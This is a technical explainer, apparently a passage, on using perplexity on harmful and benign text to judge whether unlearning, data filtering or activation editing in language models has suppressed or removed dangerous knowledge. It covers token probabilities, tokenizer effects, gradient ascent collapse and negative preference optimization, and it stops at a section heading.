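# Perplexity on harmful text as a measure of suppressed knowledge in language models

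## What perplexity on harmful text measures and why it is used

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Developers have long used it to compare language models on ordinary text, where lower is better. AI safety researchers also measure it on harmful text, such as expert writing on a dangerous branch of biology, before and after a safety intervention. They take a rise in perplexity as a sign that the intervention suppressed what the model had learned. They also measure perplexity on benign text to see how much else the intervention damaged.

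Many papers call the harmful text the forget set and the benign text the retain set. Researchers often use harmless text as a stand-in for the harmful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of Spanish from one small model and knowledge of biology from another.

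Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Pretraining data filtering takes harmful text out of the training data, so the model never learns from it. Activation editing alters the intermediate numbers that a network computes while processing text, to weaken the signal from harmful content. Any of these interventions can make harmful text less probable under the model. That change is suppression, whether or not the knowledge is gone. Removal is stronger and requires that the knowledge be absent from the model's weights, as in a model that never learned it. Perplexity measures suppression directly, but removal has to be inferred, and high perplexity alone is not enough to establish it.

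### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given the preceding tokens. To score an existing text, an evaluator doesn't need the model to write anything, but feeds in the whole text and records the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position.

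Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks with every added token, so a long text always looks less probable than a short one, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*. The remedy is to take logarithms and average. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the actual tokens. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

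perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens scored, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it.

Suppose a model is given the word "Aspirin" and the text continues "thins the blood", followed by a full stop. The model assigns probability 0.1 to "thins", 0.5 to "the", 0.8 to "blood" and 0.25 to the full stop. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39 nats. They add up to about 4.6, so the loss is 1.15 nats per token and the perplexity is exp(1.15), or 3.2. Now suppose an intervention lowers the probability of "blood" from 0.8 to 0.001 and leaves the other three unchanged. The loss rises to 2.82 and the perplexity to about 17. The whole change comes from "blood", which in this case is the word that carries the medical fact.

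A perplexity of k means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options (*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026). Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a toy language of three words (red, blue and green). A model that gives each word probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a lower perplexity, 1.89, on the text "red red red red blue" because its probabilities fit that text better.

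They also trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million more. A model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. A model that also used the preceding word scored 170, and one that used the two preceding words scored 109.

### Why researchers use it on harmful text

The argument for the measure is that training lowers the loss on the training text and on text like it. A model that has learned which enzyme breaks down a given toxin will give the enzyme's name a high probability when a paper mentions the toxin, while a model that hasn't learned this will spread its probability over many names. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) states the general premise that the more firmly a model has memorised something, the lower its perplexity on it usually is.

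The premise is reasonable as a tendency, but it does not support every inference people draw from it. Many things besides subject knowledge make text predictable, including grammar, stock phrases and the layout of a journal article. Low perplexity also does not prove that a model's knowledge is correct, since a model can give high probability to a false statement. High perplexity on harmful text can come from lost knowledge, training to refuse, an unfamiliar format or collapse, which is a general breakdown of the model's predictions.

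Much of perplexity's appeal is practical. Scoring a text takes one pass through the network for each stretch that fits into the model's input, and common software returns the average loss directly, as Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows in a few lines of code. Researchers don't have to write exam questions, sample answers or use a second model to grade them. The loss also changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so researchers can follow small changes through a training run. It can also separate models that would all score near chance on an exam. Random guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, and a weak model scores close to that whether or not an intervention worked.

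Small models can score too poorly on question benchmarks to show whether filtering had an effect, which leaves loss as the more useful measure. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and at first tried question benchmarks on the smaller ones too. Even the unfiltered models did so poorly that the scores gave no signal about filtering, so they used loss for all sizes and kept the questions for the largest. Shilov and colleagues used loss because their models, at 64 million and 254 million parameters, were too small for meaningful results on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. They concede that loss may not track performance on real tasks and cannot conclusively show that a dangerous capability is gone.

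Jurafsky and Martin had already advised similar caution with ordinary language models. They recommend perplexity as a quick check on a possible improvement, followed where possible by a test on the real task, because the two usually move together but need not. Measuring suppression requires more care because some methods act directly on the quantity being measured. One version of token filtering switches off the training signal from medical tokens, so it intervenes directly on the loss for those tokens. Rathi and Radford call loss a somewhat "privileged" measure for that reason, so they also test the largest models on medical questions. The problem is worse when an unlearning method trains a model to have a high loss on harmful text, because a good result on the measure then shows only that the model met its training objective.

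### Fixed points on the scale

Perplexity cannot fall below 1, the value for a model that gives every actual token probability 1. It has no upper limit, but the number of tokens in the vocabulary, V, is a natural reference point. A model that gives each token probability 1/V has a loss of log V and a perplexity of V on any text. Training starts near this perplexity because untrained networks, set up in the modern way, make nearly uniform predictions (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*).

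Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its successor Llama 3 has about 128,000.

| Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certainty about every actual token |
| 2 | 7.4 | As uncertain as a choice among about 7 tokens |
| 4 | 55 | As uncertain as a choice among 55 tokens |
| 8 | 2,981 | As uncertain as a choice among about 3,000 tokens |
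| 10.37 | 32,000 | Uniform guess with Llama 2's vocabulary |
| 11.76 | 128,000 | Uniform guess with Llama 3's vocabulary |
| 15 | 3.3 million | Far worse than a uniform guess with either |

Each extra nat of loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, so equal steps in loss produce larger and larger steps in perplexity. An increase of seven nats raises perplexity from 3 to 3,300, or from 3,000 to 3.3 million.

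A perplexity above V means that the model gives the actual tokens less probability, on average (by geometric mean), than a uniform random guess would. Ignorance of the subject would not raise perplexity this high. A person who knows no virology can still tell that "the" is a likelier next word than "xylophone" in a virology paper, and a language model trained on ordinary English will also give "the" a higher probability. Even the *Wall Street Journal* model that used only word frequencies, without context, had a perplexity below 1,000. To exceed V, a model must concentrate its probability on wrong tokens. An intervention can cause this by training the model away from the correct words, or by damaging the network so badly that it predicts the same few tokens everywhere.

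A better reference point is therefore a never-exposed model, which is trained in the same way on the same data, minus the harmful text. Its loss on harmful text shows what loss to expect from an otherwise competent model that really doesn't know the subject. The idea comes from the definition of unlearning. Qiu and colleagues explain that the classical aim of unlearning was a model that behaves indistinguishably from one retrained without the unwanted data. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, call such a retrained model the gold standard.

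Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats on a set of virology papers, and the never-exposed model has a loss of 3. Three unlearning methods raise the original model's loss to 2.5, 3 and 9. If higher perplexity is treated as better, the third method ranks first, with a perplexity of 8,100 against 20 for the never-exposed model. But the extra 6 nats cannot represent further removal, because the never-exposed model has no knowledge of the subject to remove and its loss is only 3. They show that the third model is abnormal, and an attacker could even tell its predictions apart from the never-exposed model's. At a loss of 2.5, the model still predicts the harmful text better than the never-exposed model does. A loss of 3 is consistent with removal but does not establish it, because a model that still holds the knowledge in its weights can have the same average loss.

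Retraining a large model from scratch to get one reference number is too expensive for most researchers, and outsiders usually lack the training data, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that the retrained model generally cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. Retraining is feasible in small-scale studies. Shilov and colleagues generated the stories for their Spanish experiment by translating English ones, so they knew which language each text was in and could train a model on none of the Spanish. Exposure is harder to control with real data. Their biology experiment relied on topic labels for whole Wikipedia articles, and they expected some biology to remain in articles filed under other topics. A model trained on the remaining articles has therefore seen a little biology, and its loss is lower than that of a model that has seen none, by an unknown amount.

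### What averaging hides

Perplexity reduces a text to one average, which a few extreme tokens can dominate. If 95 tokens of a 100-token text have a loss of 2 nats and the other five have a loss of 30, the mean is (95 × 2 + 5 × 30) / 100 = 3.4 nats, and the perplexity is 30. Without the five outliers, it would be 7.4. Someone who saw only the rise from 7.4 to 30 would think the model had become worse at predicting the whole text, even though it predicts 95% of the tokens as well as before. Shilov and colleagues name this possibility as a weakness of loss as a proxy. They plot the losses of individual tokens to rule it out, and also report a calibrated loss, computed after a small correction to the model's output scores.

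Models that nobody has tampered with also give some tokens extremely low probabilities. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) describes a scientific abstract that contains the odd phrase "distortions-sensitive". Llama 3 8B, an untampered model, gave the token "distort" a probability of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, which is a loss of 13.1 nats, above the uniform level of 11.8. The three tokens of the phrase had an average perplexity of about 555,000, among the top 0.18% of values in abstracts from the same journal. A loss above the uniform level is therefore evidence of an intervention when it is an average over thousands of tokens, but not when it comes from a single token.

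Qiu and colleagues report that some researchers replace each token's probability with its rank because of this variance. The most probable token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. A rank cannot exceed the vocabulary size, so a single extreme value distorts the result less.

The average can also hide a real effect, because only a few tokens in most sentences depend on the fact at issue. If five tokens in a text of 100 carry the dangerous content, and an intervention raises their loss from 1 nat to 5, the mean rises by only 0.2 and perplexity by only 22%, even though the typical probability the model gives those five tokens falls from 37% to less than 1%. Lee and colleagues therefore score only the words that name the relevant entity, since the template phrases around them are predictable whether or not the model retains the knowledge. Rathi and Radford similarly deleted unrelated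 tokens from the medical text when they prepared their test articles.

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) tests for the same concern by comparing pairs of prompts, one correct and one incorrect, that differ in a few pivotal words. The correct prompt should have the lower perplexity, and most of the difference should come from the pivotal words. If it comes from elsewhere, the model has reached the expected ranking for some other reason. Similarly, a rise in perplexity on harmful text could come from the names, quantities and procedures, or from less relevant tokens such as commas.

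Published perplexities for the same model and test set can also differ because of how the evaluator averages over documents. If one document has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 6, their perplexities are 7.4 and 403, with a mean of 205. Averaging the losses first gives a mean loss of 4 and a perplexity of 55. Both methods are valid, but averaging the perplexities gives far more weight to the document that the model predicts worst, because the exponential is taken before the averaging. Document length matters too if the evaluator averages over tokens instead of documents. If the easy document has 900 tokens and the hard one 100, the mean loss is 2.4 and the perplexity is 11, compared with 205 from averaging the two documents' perplexities.

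Perplexity also depends on how much context the model has for each prediction. Models can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so evaluators split long documents into pieces, and the tokens at the start of each piece have little context. Hugging Face measured the perplexity of gpt2-large on a standard set of Wikipedia text. It was 19.44 with separate pieces of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 with overlapping pieces that gave most tokens at least 512 earlier tokens of context. If an intervention changed perplexity on harmful text by three points at similarly low values, the change would be no larger than the one caused by how the text was split.

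### Expert text and compliant answers

Papers use "harmful text" for two different kinds of material. The first is expert writing on a dangerous subject, such as research papers, textbook chapters and encyclopedia articles. A model must have learned something about the subject to predict this text well. The second is a compliant answer to a harmful request, such as a reply that begins "Sure, here are the steps" and then gives them. Predicting the reply also requires knowledge if the steps are technical, but it depends too on the probability the model assigns to a compliant reply and on whether the wording resembles the model's usual style.

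Safety training can raise a model's perplexity on harmful text without removing the underlying knowledge. A chat model that has learned to refuse will give a low probability to the cheerful opening of a compliant answer, and perhaps to the rest of the answer if it continues in the same tone, although the facts remain in its weights. The same model may predict a virology textbook very well, because a textbook contains no request to refuse.

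Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, found a large gap between harmful and ordinary text in a model that had not undergone unlearning. They measured the loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on HEx-PHI, a benchmark built around 330 harmful instructions, and on two sets of ordinary instructions. The loss was 8.54 on the harmful data and between 1.82 and 1.95 on the ordinary data, or perplexities of about 5,100 and 6 to 7. After further training on ordinary instructions, the losses on the ordinary data fell to between 1.08 and 1.24, while the harmful loss fell only to 8.09. They interpret this stability as a sign that safety behaviour occupies a distinct region of the model's loss landscape that ordinary fine-tuning leaves largely unchanged.

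When perplexity is used to measure lost knowledge, a model's score should be compared with its own score before the intervention. Here, the model had a perplexity in the thousands on harmful text and in single digits on benign text before any attempt at unlearning. Without that baseline, the same values in a results table would look like evidence that unlearning had worked very well.

Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis of multiple-choice questions helps explain how an answer's form can affect the loss more than its content. They split the loss on the correct answer into three parts, which come from giving any of the listed options at all, picking the right one among them, and spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part. In an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the loss on correct answers to the exam benchmark MMLU averaged about 135 bits, of which 95.5 came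 from giving a listed option at all. Their work is about tokenizers, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. An intervention that makes a model unlikely to answer in the expected form will raise the loss on every compliant answer, even if the model would still prefer the correct procedure to a wrong one once it had begun answering.

Some experimental evidence supports treating knowledge and behaviour as separate targets. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) reports that an objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for the paper's own objective, which was built to reduce toxic language. A rise in perplexity on abusive replies is therefore evidence of something different from a rise on biology papers, and success on one gives little reason to expect success on the other.

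### Why values from different tokenizers do not compare

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Loss is averaged per token, so two models that predict a text equally well can have different losses and perplexities if their tokenizers split it into different numbers of tokens. For example, two models might assign a passage the same total probability, equivalent to a total loss of 120 nats. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 40 tokens, its loss is 3 nats per token and its perplexity is about 20. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 60 tokens, its loss is 2 nats per token and its perplexity is about 7.4.

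*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on the same Wikipedia text and found that differences in tokenization shifted perplexity by up to 21.6%. Very high values are even harder to compare, because the perplexity of uniform guessing depends on vocabulary size. A perplexity of 60,000 is worse than uniform guessing for Llama 2 but better for Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexity only between models that share a tokenizer.

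The usual repair is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

Both models in the example come out at 0.87 bits per byte, as they should.

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte does not fully remove the effect of the tokenizer. Models that have learned nothing should all score the same, but their scores differ with the tokenizer. With uniform predictions on English web text, the score is best for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse for smaller or larger ones. Two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. The measure is also a weak guide to ability among trained models. For one network that its developers trained with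 85 different tokenizers on the same documents, the correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on a mathematics test. A strong negative correlation would have meant that better prediction goes with better performance.

These problems do not affect comparisons within one model. When researchers unlearn something from a model or edit its activations, the tokenizer stays the same, so if the text and context length are also unchanged, the difference in loss reflects only the intervention. Researchers who filter training data can avoid the same problems by training the filtered and unfiltered models with one tokenizer. It is clear what it means for a method to raise a given model's loss on a given text from 2 to 4. But ranking methods by the harmful-text perplexities in different papers has no clear meaning, because the models and texts differ.

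## Gradient ascent: very high perplexity in a broken model

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. It trains a model to predict harmful text as badly as possible, so it raises perplexity on that text directly. If training continues long enough, the model also loses the ability to predict ordinary text, and its answers turn into gibberish or repeated characters.

### How gradient ascent works

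Ordinary training computes the model's loss on a batch of text and then the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the model's weights. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent takes the same step in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ + λ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for its loss on the harmful text, ∇L for the gradient and λ for the step size.

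*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rationale for gradient ascent. The original training lowered the loss on the harmful text, so raising it again should roughly reverse that part of the training and leave something like a model that was never trained on the text. Yao, Xu and Liu chose the method in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) because it needs only examples of bad answers and takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

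Describing gradient ascent as training in "reverse" is imprecise, because harmful and benign text shaped the weights together over a long training run. A step that raises the loss on harmful text as fast as possible does not necessarily lead back towards a model trained only on the benign text.

### Why nothing stops the loss from rising

Gradient ascent has no natural end point, because a token's loss, −log p, grows without limit as its probability p approaches zero. In gradient descent, by contrast, loss cannot fall below zero, and the steps shrink as the model gets close.

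Gradient ascent also pushes harder on a token as the token becomes less likely. The model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes down the logit of the actual token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The strength is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001. Yin, Liu and colleagues point out in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) that the objective therefore has no stable point where training could settle.

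When each step of gradient ascent raises the loss by nearly the same amount, perplexity grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 0.1 nats to the loss on a one-token answer. Perplexity is 22,000 times its original value after 100 steps and 485 million times after 200. These figures differ only because of the number of training steps.

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, prove that if gradient ascent raises the loss without limit, the last layer's weights or gradients must also become arbitrarily large. A token's loss can exceed the gap between the highest logit and its own logit by at most log V, where V is the vocabulary size. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, a loss of 30 nats therefore needs a gap of at least 19.6. If the loss grows without limit, so must the logits. The last layer computes them by multiplying its weights by its inputs,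 so if the inputs stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. Otherwise, the layer's gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps.

The proof covers multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks like the feedforward blocks in language models. A second theorem extends the instability result to earlier layers. In experiments with language models, Garg and colleagues found that the feedforward weights also grew excessively under the gradient difference method, which combines ascent on harmful text with ordinary training on benign text.

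### How the damage reaches other text

A harmful answer contains commas, articles and common verbs as well as dangerous details, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of all of them. The model uses the same weights to predict those words in benign text, and the objective has no term that preserves these predictions. The model can easily make harmful text very improbable by putting nearly all the probability on one irrelevant token, such as a space, in every context.

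Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WPN*, measured the damage in six models from the open OPT and GPT-Neo families. They ran gradient ascent on 500 harmful prompts that the original models had answered harmfully, then measured the models' accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell in all six models. It fell to about zero in three of them, including the largest OPT model, which had scored 64.4%. In the least damaged model, it fell from 57.3% to 29.1%.

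The damage was less visible on tests where random guessing scores high. The same large OPT model fell only from 59.1% to 55.8% on WinoGrande, which offers two options per question. Despite the damage, between 17% and 34% of the six models' answers to the harmful prompts were still harmful.

The breakdown can be very fast. Yin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a model with about a billion parameters that had already undergone unlearning with another method. The loss on benign text rose into the hundreds within roughly ten steps. A loss of 100 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 10⁴³.

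Shorter runs can fail in the opposite way. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can easily train a never-exposed model for comparison.

When the task was to forget 1% of the data, the unlearned model scored 0.596 on the benchmark's measure of general ability, nearly the same as the 0.597 of a model never exposed to that data. But it had forgotten too little: it still gave the answers it was supposed to forget a probability of 0.477, compared with 0.166 for the never-exposed model. When the task was to forget 5%, the unlearned model's general ability fell to 0.008, which made it useless, probably because the larger set of text to forget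 meant more training steps.

### Harmless answers from broken models

Yao and colleagues were among the first to use gradient ascent against harmful answers. They trained three models on harmful questions and answers, computing the loss only on the answers, and used a moderation model to judge the new outputs. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share of harmful answers fell from 54% to 2% on the prompts used in unlearning and from 51.5% to 1% on new harmful prompts. The outputs across the experiments were mostly whitespace or nonsense. Yao and colleagues accepted this because they had given the models no examples of good answers and their priority was to stop the harmful ones.

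In a preliminary experiment with a smaller model, they also found that loss was a poor measure of success. The loss on the harmful answers passed 60 after about 200 batches of training, but the model kept answering harmfully until about 1,000 batches. Their formula adds up the loss over all the tokens in an answer, so converting 60 to a perplexity requires knowing how long the answers were.

The mismatch probably occurs because a harmful question has many possible harmful answers, and the loss covers only the ones in the dataset. A model can stop producing those and still produce others.

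By 1,000 batches, the model had also stopped making sense on ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it just repeated "### Answer:". In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues therefore penalized the model for drifting from the original model's predictions on normal prompts. One variant also trained it to give random, unrelated answers to the harmful prompts. Based on scores from a reward model, which rates the quality of answers, they concluded that usefulness on normal prompts stayed close to the original level.

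Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) got a much less favourable result for the same approach in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*. They compared gradient ascent, with and without the random answers, against three other methods. Fine-tuning trains the model on safe answers. The task vector method trains a copy on harmful answers and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Their own method, SKU, refines this subtraction by adding training objectives to diversify the harmful knowledge and protect normal answers. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B on harmful prompts from the unlearning data.

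| Method | Harmful answers | Perplexity of answers to harmful prompts | Perplexity of answers to normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 16.27 | 19.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 52% | 17.63 | 15.78 |
| Task vector | 35% | 23.59 | 72.22 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | above 1,000 | above 1,000 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 3.5% | above 1,000 | above 1,000 |
| SKU | 3% | 27.07 | 24.86 |

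Both forms of gradient ascent also had perplexity above 1,000 on harmful and normal prompts in the other two models tested. Their low rates of harmful answers are less impressive than they look, because Liu and colleagues counted whitespace and random text as harmless. The researchers warn that harmfulness should not be judged by perplexity alone. Fine-tuning, for example, had the lowest perplexity on normal prompts, but more than half its answers to harmful prompts remained harmful.

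### Perplexity of generated text

The perplexities in that table differ from perplexity on harmful text in both the text and the model that scores it. Liu and colleagues let each unlearned model write its own answers, then applied the usual perplexity formula to the probabilities that a separate reference model, GPT-2, assigned to those answers. Researchers use this perplexity of generated text to measure fluency.

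Low perplexity is desirable even for answers to harmful prompts, because a fluent refusal is better than gibberish. When perplexity is measured on a fixed harmful text, researchers instead interpret a rise as suppression. The table reports GPT-2's perplexity on the model's answers, so a figure above 1,000 means that GPT-2 assigned those answers low probability. It does not measure how probable a harmful answer was under the unlearned model.

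Low values can mislead too. After 50 spaces in a row, a reference model will assign a high probability to another space. If that probability is 0.99 for each new space, the loss is 0.01 nats and the perplexity is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1, even though the answer is useless. Random characters would score in the thousands, so two equally broken models can have very different perplexities.

Yao and colleagues marked fluency as "not meaningful" when more than 80% of the generated text repeated a single character. They also reported the share of unique tokens, which fell from 0.787 to 0.118 for one model after gradient ascent. Some of their fluency figures are below 1, which is impossible for a perplexity, so they are probably losses.

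### What happened to the distance from the never-exposed model

Zhang and colleagues examined collapse more closely with Llama 2 7B on TOFU. They measured forget quality, which is the p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model's scores on the forgotten questions could come from the same distribution as the never-exposed model's. They treated any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

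A higher loss did not always mean better unlearning. As gradient ascent continued, forget quality rose briefly and then fell sharply, while general ability dropped to zero. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step when the task was to forget 1% of the data, and never reached 0.05 when it was to forget 5% or 10%. Over the same training, the model's predictions on the forgotten text moved further and further from the original model's, first approaching those of the never-exposed model and then going past them.

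Stopping at the peak would help, but Zhang and colleagues found that its timing varied from task to task with no discernible pattern. Finding the peak also requires a model that was never exposed to the data being unlearned, which developers of large models don't have.

### Negative preference optimization

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push as the model forgets. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only the rejected ones. The training loss is

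L_NPO = (2/β) · E[ log( 1 + (p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x))^β ) ]

where E is the average over the harmful examples, p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, p_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the original model, and β is a positive number set in advance. Minimising this loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight:

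W = 2 p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_ref^β)

The two models are identical at the start, so W is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less probable, W shrinks towards zero. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 50 nats less probable has a weight of about 0.013, so its gradient under NPO is little more than 1% of what it would be under gradient ascent. As β approaches zero, W stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

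Zhang and colleagues proved this difference in speed for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, when there are no more examples to forget than input dimensions and the examples overlap little. The distance between the model's logits on those examples and their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

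In the earlier illustration, each ascent step added 0.1 nats. With NPO's weight applied and β set to 1, perplexity would instead grow by a factor of about 18 after 100 steps and 38 after 200, compared with 22,000 and 485 million without the weight. Perplexity still has no upper limit, because the training loss approaches its minimum of zero only as the answer's probability approaches zero.

On TOFU, NPO combined with ordinary training on the benign text was the only method that forgot 10% of the data with a forget quality above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's general ability. Adding some benign training also improved forget quality, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that this training preserves grammar and the usual form of an answer, so the model answers fluently but wrongly, much as a model that had never seen the data would. This is evidence against treating damage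 to language as a by-product of thorough forgetting, because the damage makes the model less like one that never learned the facts.

Yin and colleagues show that because the weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, the push on every token fades once a single token becomes extremely improbable. They tested 14 unlearning methods, nine of them based on NPO or a closely related method, on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Some tokens in the forgotten answers fell to a probability of about 10⁻¹³, a loss of 30 nats, while the average token probability stayed between 0.29 and 0.83, depending on the method. Such outliers can dominate the average loss.

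They also measured the margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct token and the most likely alternative, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. Across the 14 methods and three model sizes, the margin stayed above the never-exposed model's in 41 of 42 cases, so the models still favoured the forgotten answers too much. The one exception was a model whose general ability had collapsed.

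### Objectives with a stopping point

Newer methods try to define when a token has become uncertain enough and stop there. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues train on the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all tokens are equally likely. The loss for each token position is

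max(0, τ log V − H)

where H is the entropy and τ is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches the target, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. With τ at 0.5 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the target is 5.9 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 358 tokens. BLADE, their full method, also limits training to a small set of added weights and repairs damage to benign text before each forgetting step.

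To see whether the stopping point mattered, they replaced this loss with others and left the rest of the method unchanged. The task was to forget text from the Harry Potter books and retain related knowledge. The full method scored 0.658 on retained knowledge and removed all word-for-word recall. With gradient ascent as the forgetting loss, retained knowledge fell to 0.060, even though the other safeguards were still in place. With NPO, retained knowledge was 0.662, but the model forgot almost nothing, and word-for-word recall was 0.997. Both results come from one random seed, so small differences mean little, but the differences in retained knowledge under gradient ascent and in recall under NPO are large.

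An entropy target still doesn't reproduce the ignorance of a model that never saw the text. Such a model would be unsure about a name in the text but fairly confident about the grammar around it, whereas the target sets the same minimum uncertainty at every position. It also doesn't cap perplexity, because a model can spread its probability widely and still give the actual token very little.

Yin and colleagues try more directly to match the never-exposed model. Their method adds a push that depends on how far each token's margin is above that model's, so the push doesn't fade just because the token has become improbable. In practice it overshot, and on the smallest model the average margin ended up 30.8 nats below the never-exposed model's, while general ability fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on the same evaluation.

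Other work keeps the same target but changes how the weights are updated. Garg and colleagues pass the trainable weight changes through a bounded function, such as a sine, so that they cannot grow indefinitely. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent altogether. They train a copy of the model to memorise the unwanted text by ordinary gradient descent, then move the original model's weights in the opposite direction to the one the copy's weights moved. The size of that move still has to be chosen carefully, because they found that extreme values reduce general ability, though less than gradient ascent does.

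Partial Model Collapse, a method from 2025, deliberately causes a different kind of collapse, the loss of variety that comes from training on AI-generated text. It trains the model on its own answers to the questions it should forget, so that the original information gradually disappears from its output. The method is meant to confine the loss of variety to the unwanted material.

### Telling collapse from suppression

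Huang and colleagues give a formal definition of collapse. A model has collapsed on a set of texts if it gives one particular token a probability close to 1 in almost every context. They propose to measure this by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real next-token distribution q and the model's distribution p:

collapse = (1/n) Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p)

KL divergence is zero when the model's distribution matches the text's distribution, q, and grows as the model gives less probability to tokens that occur. It equals the expected loss minus the entropy of q, so for a fixed text it differs from the loss only by a constant. On harmful text it cannot distinguish collapse from strong suppression, because both raise the loss. It is useful on benign text, where an intervention should leave the loss almost unchanged.

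Suppose two unlearned versions of a Llama 2 model both have a loss of 12 nats on harmful text. This is a perplexity of 163,000, far above the 32,000 that uniform guessing would give. On benign text, the first model's loss has risen from 2 to 2.1, and the second's from 2 to 11. The second model has collapsed. The first is also abnormal, since ignorance alone would not produce a loss of 12, but its abnormality is largely limited to harmful text.

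A perplexity below the uniform-guess level doesn't rule out collapse. The word-frequency model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* had a perplexity of only 962, even though it made the same prediction in every context. A large language model that did the same would be useless, but its perplexity would be far below its vocabulary size.

The benign text should have the same format as the harmful text. Yao and colleagues found that if the harmful text consists of questions and answers and the benign text is book prose, a model can learn to break down whenever it sees the question format. Its loss on the prose would then look normal even though it failed on every ordinary question.

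The tokens a model predicts instead of the correct one are also informative. Two models can give a correct name the same tiny probability, while one spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives and the other puts it all on a single wrong token. Their loss on the name is the same, but their entropy and margin differ. A model that favours the same token in unrelated contexts fits the formal definition of collapse.

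Reading a sample of outputs takes less work than any of these measurements and is often enough to tell the two kinds of model apart. The sample should include answers to ordinary prompts, because either kind of model could reply to harmful prompts with nonsense. A model never trained on text about the forgotten author would usually answer a question about them with a fluent sentence and a wrong name. An answer of whitespace suggests that the intervention destroyed more than the fact.

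### Judging a method by the quantity it was trained to raise

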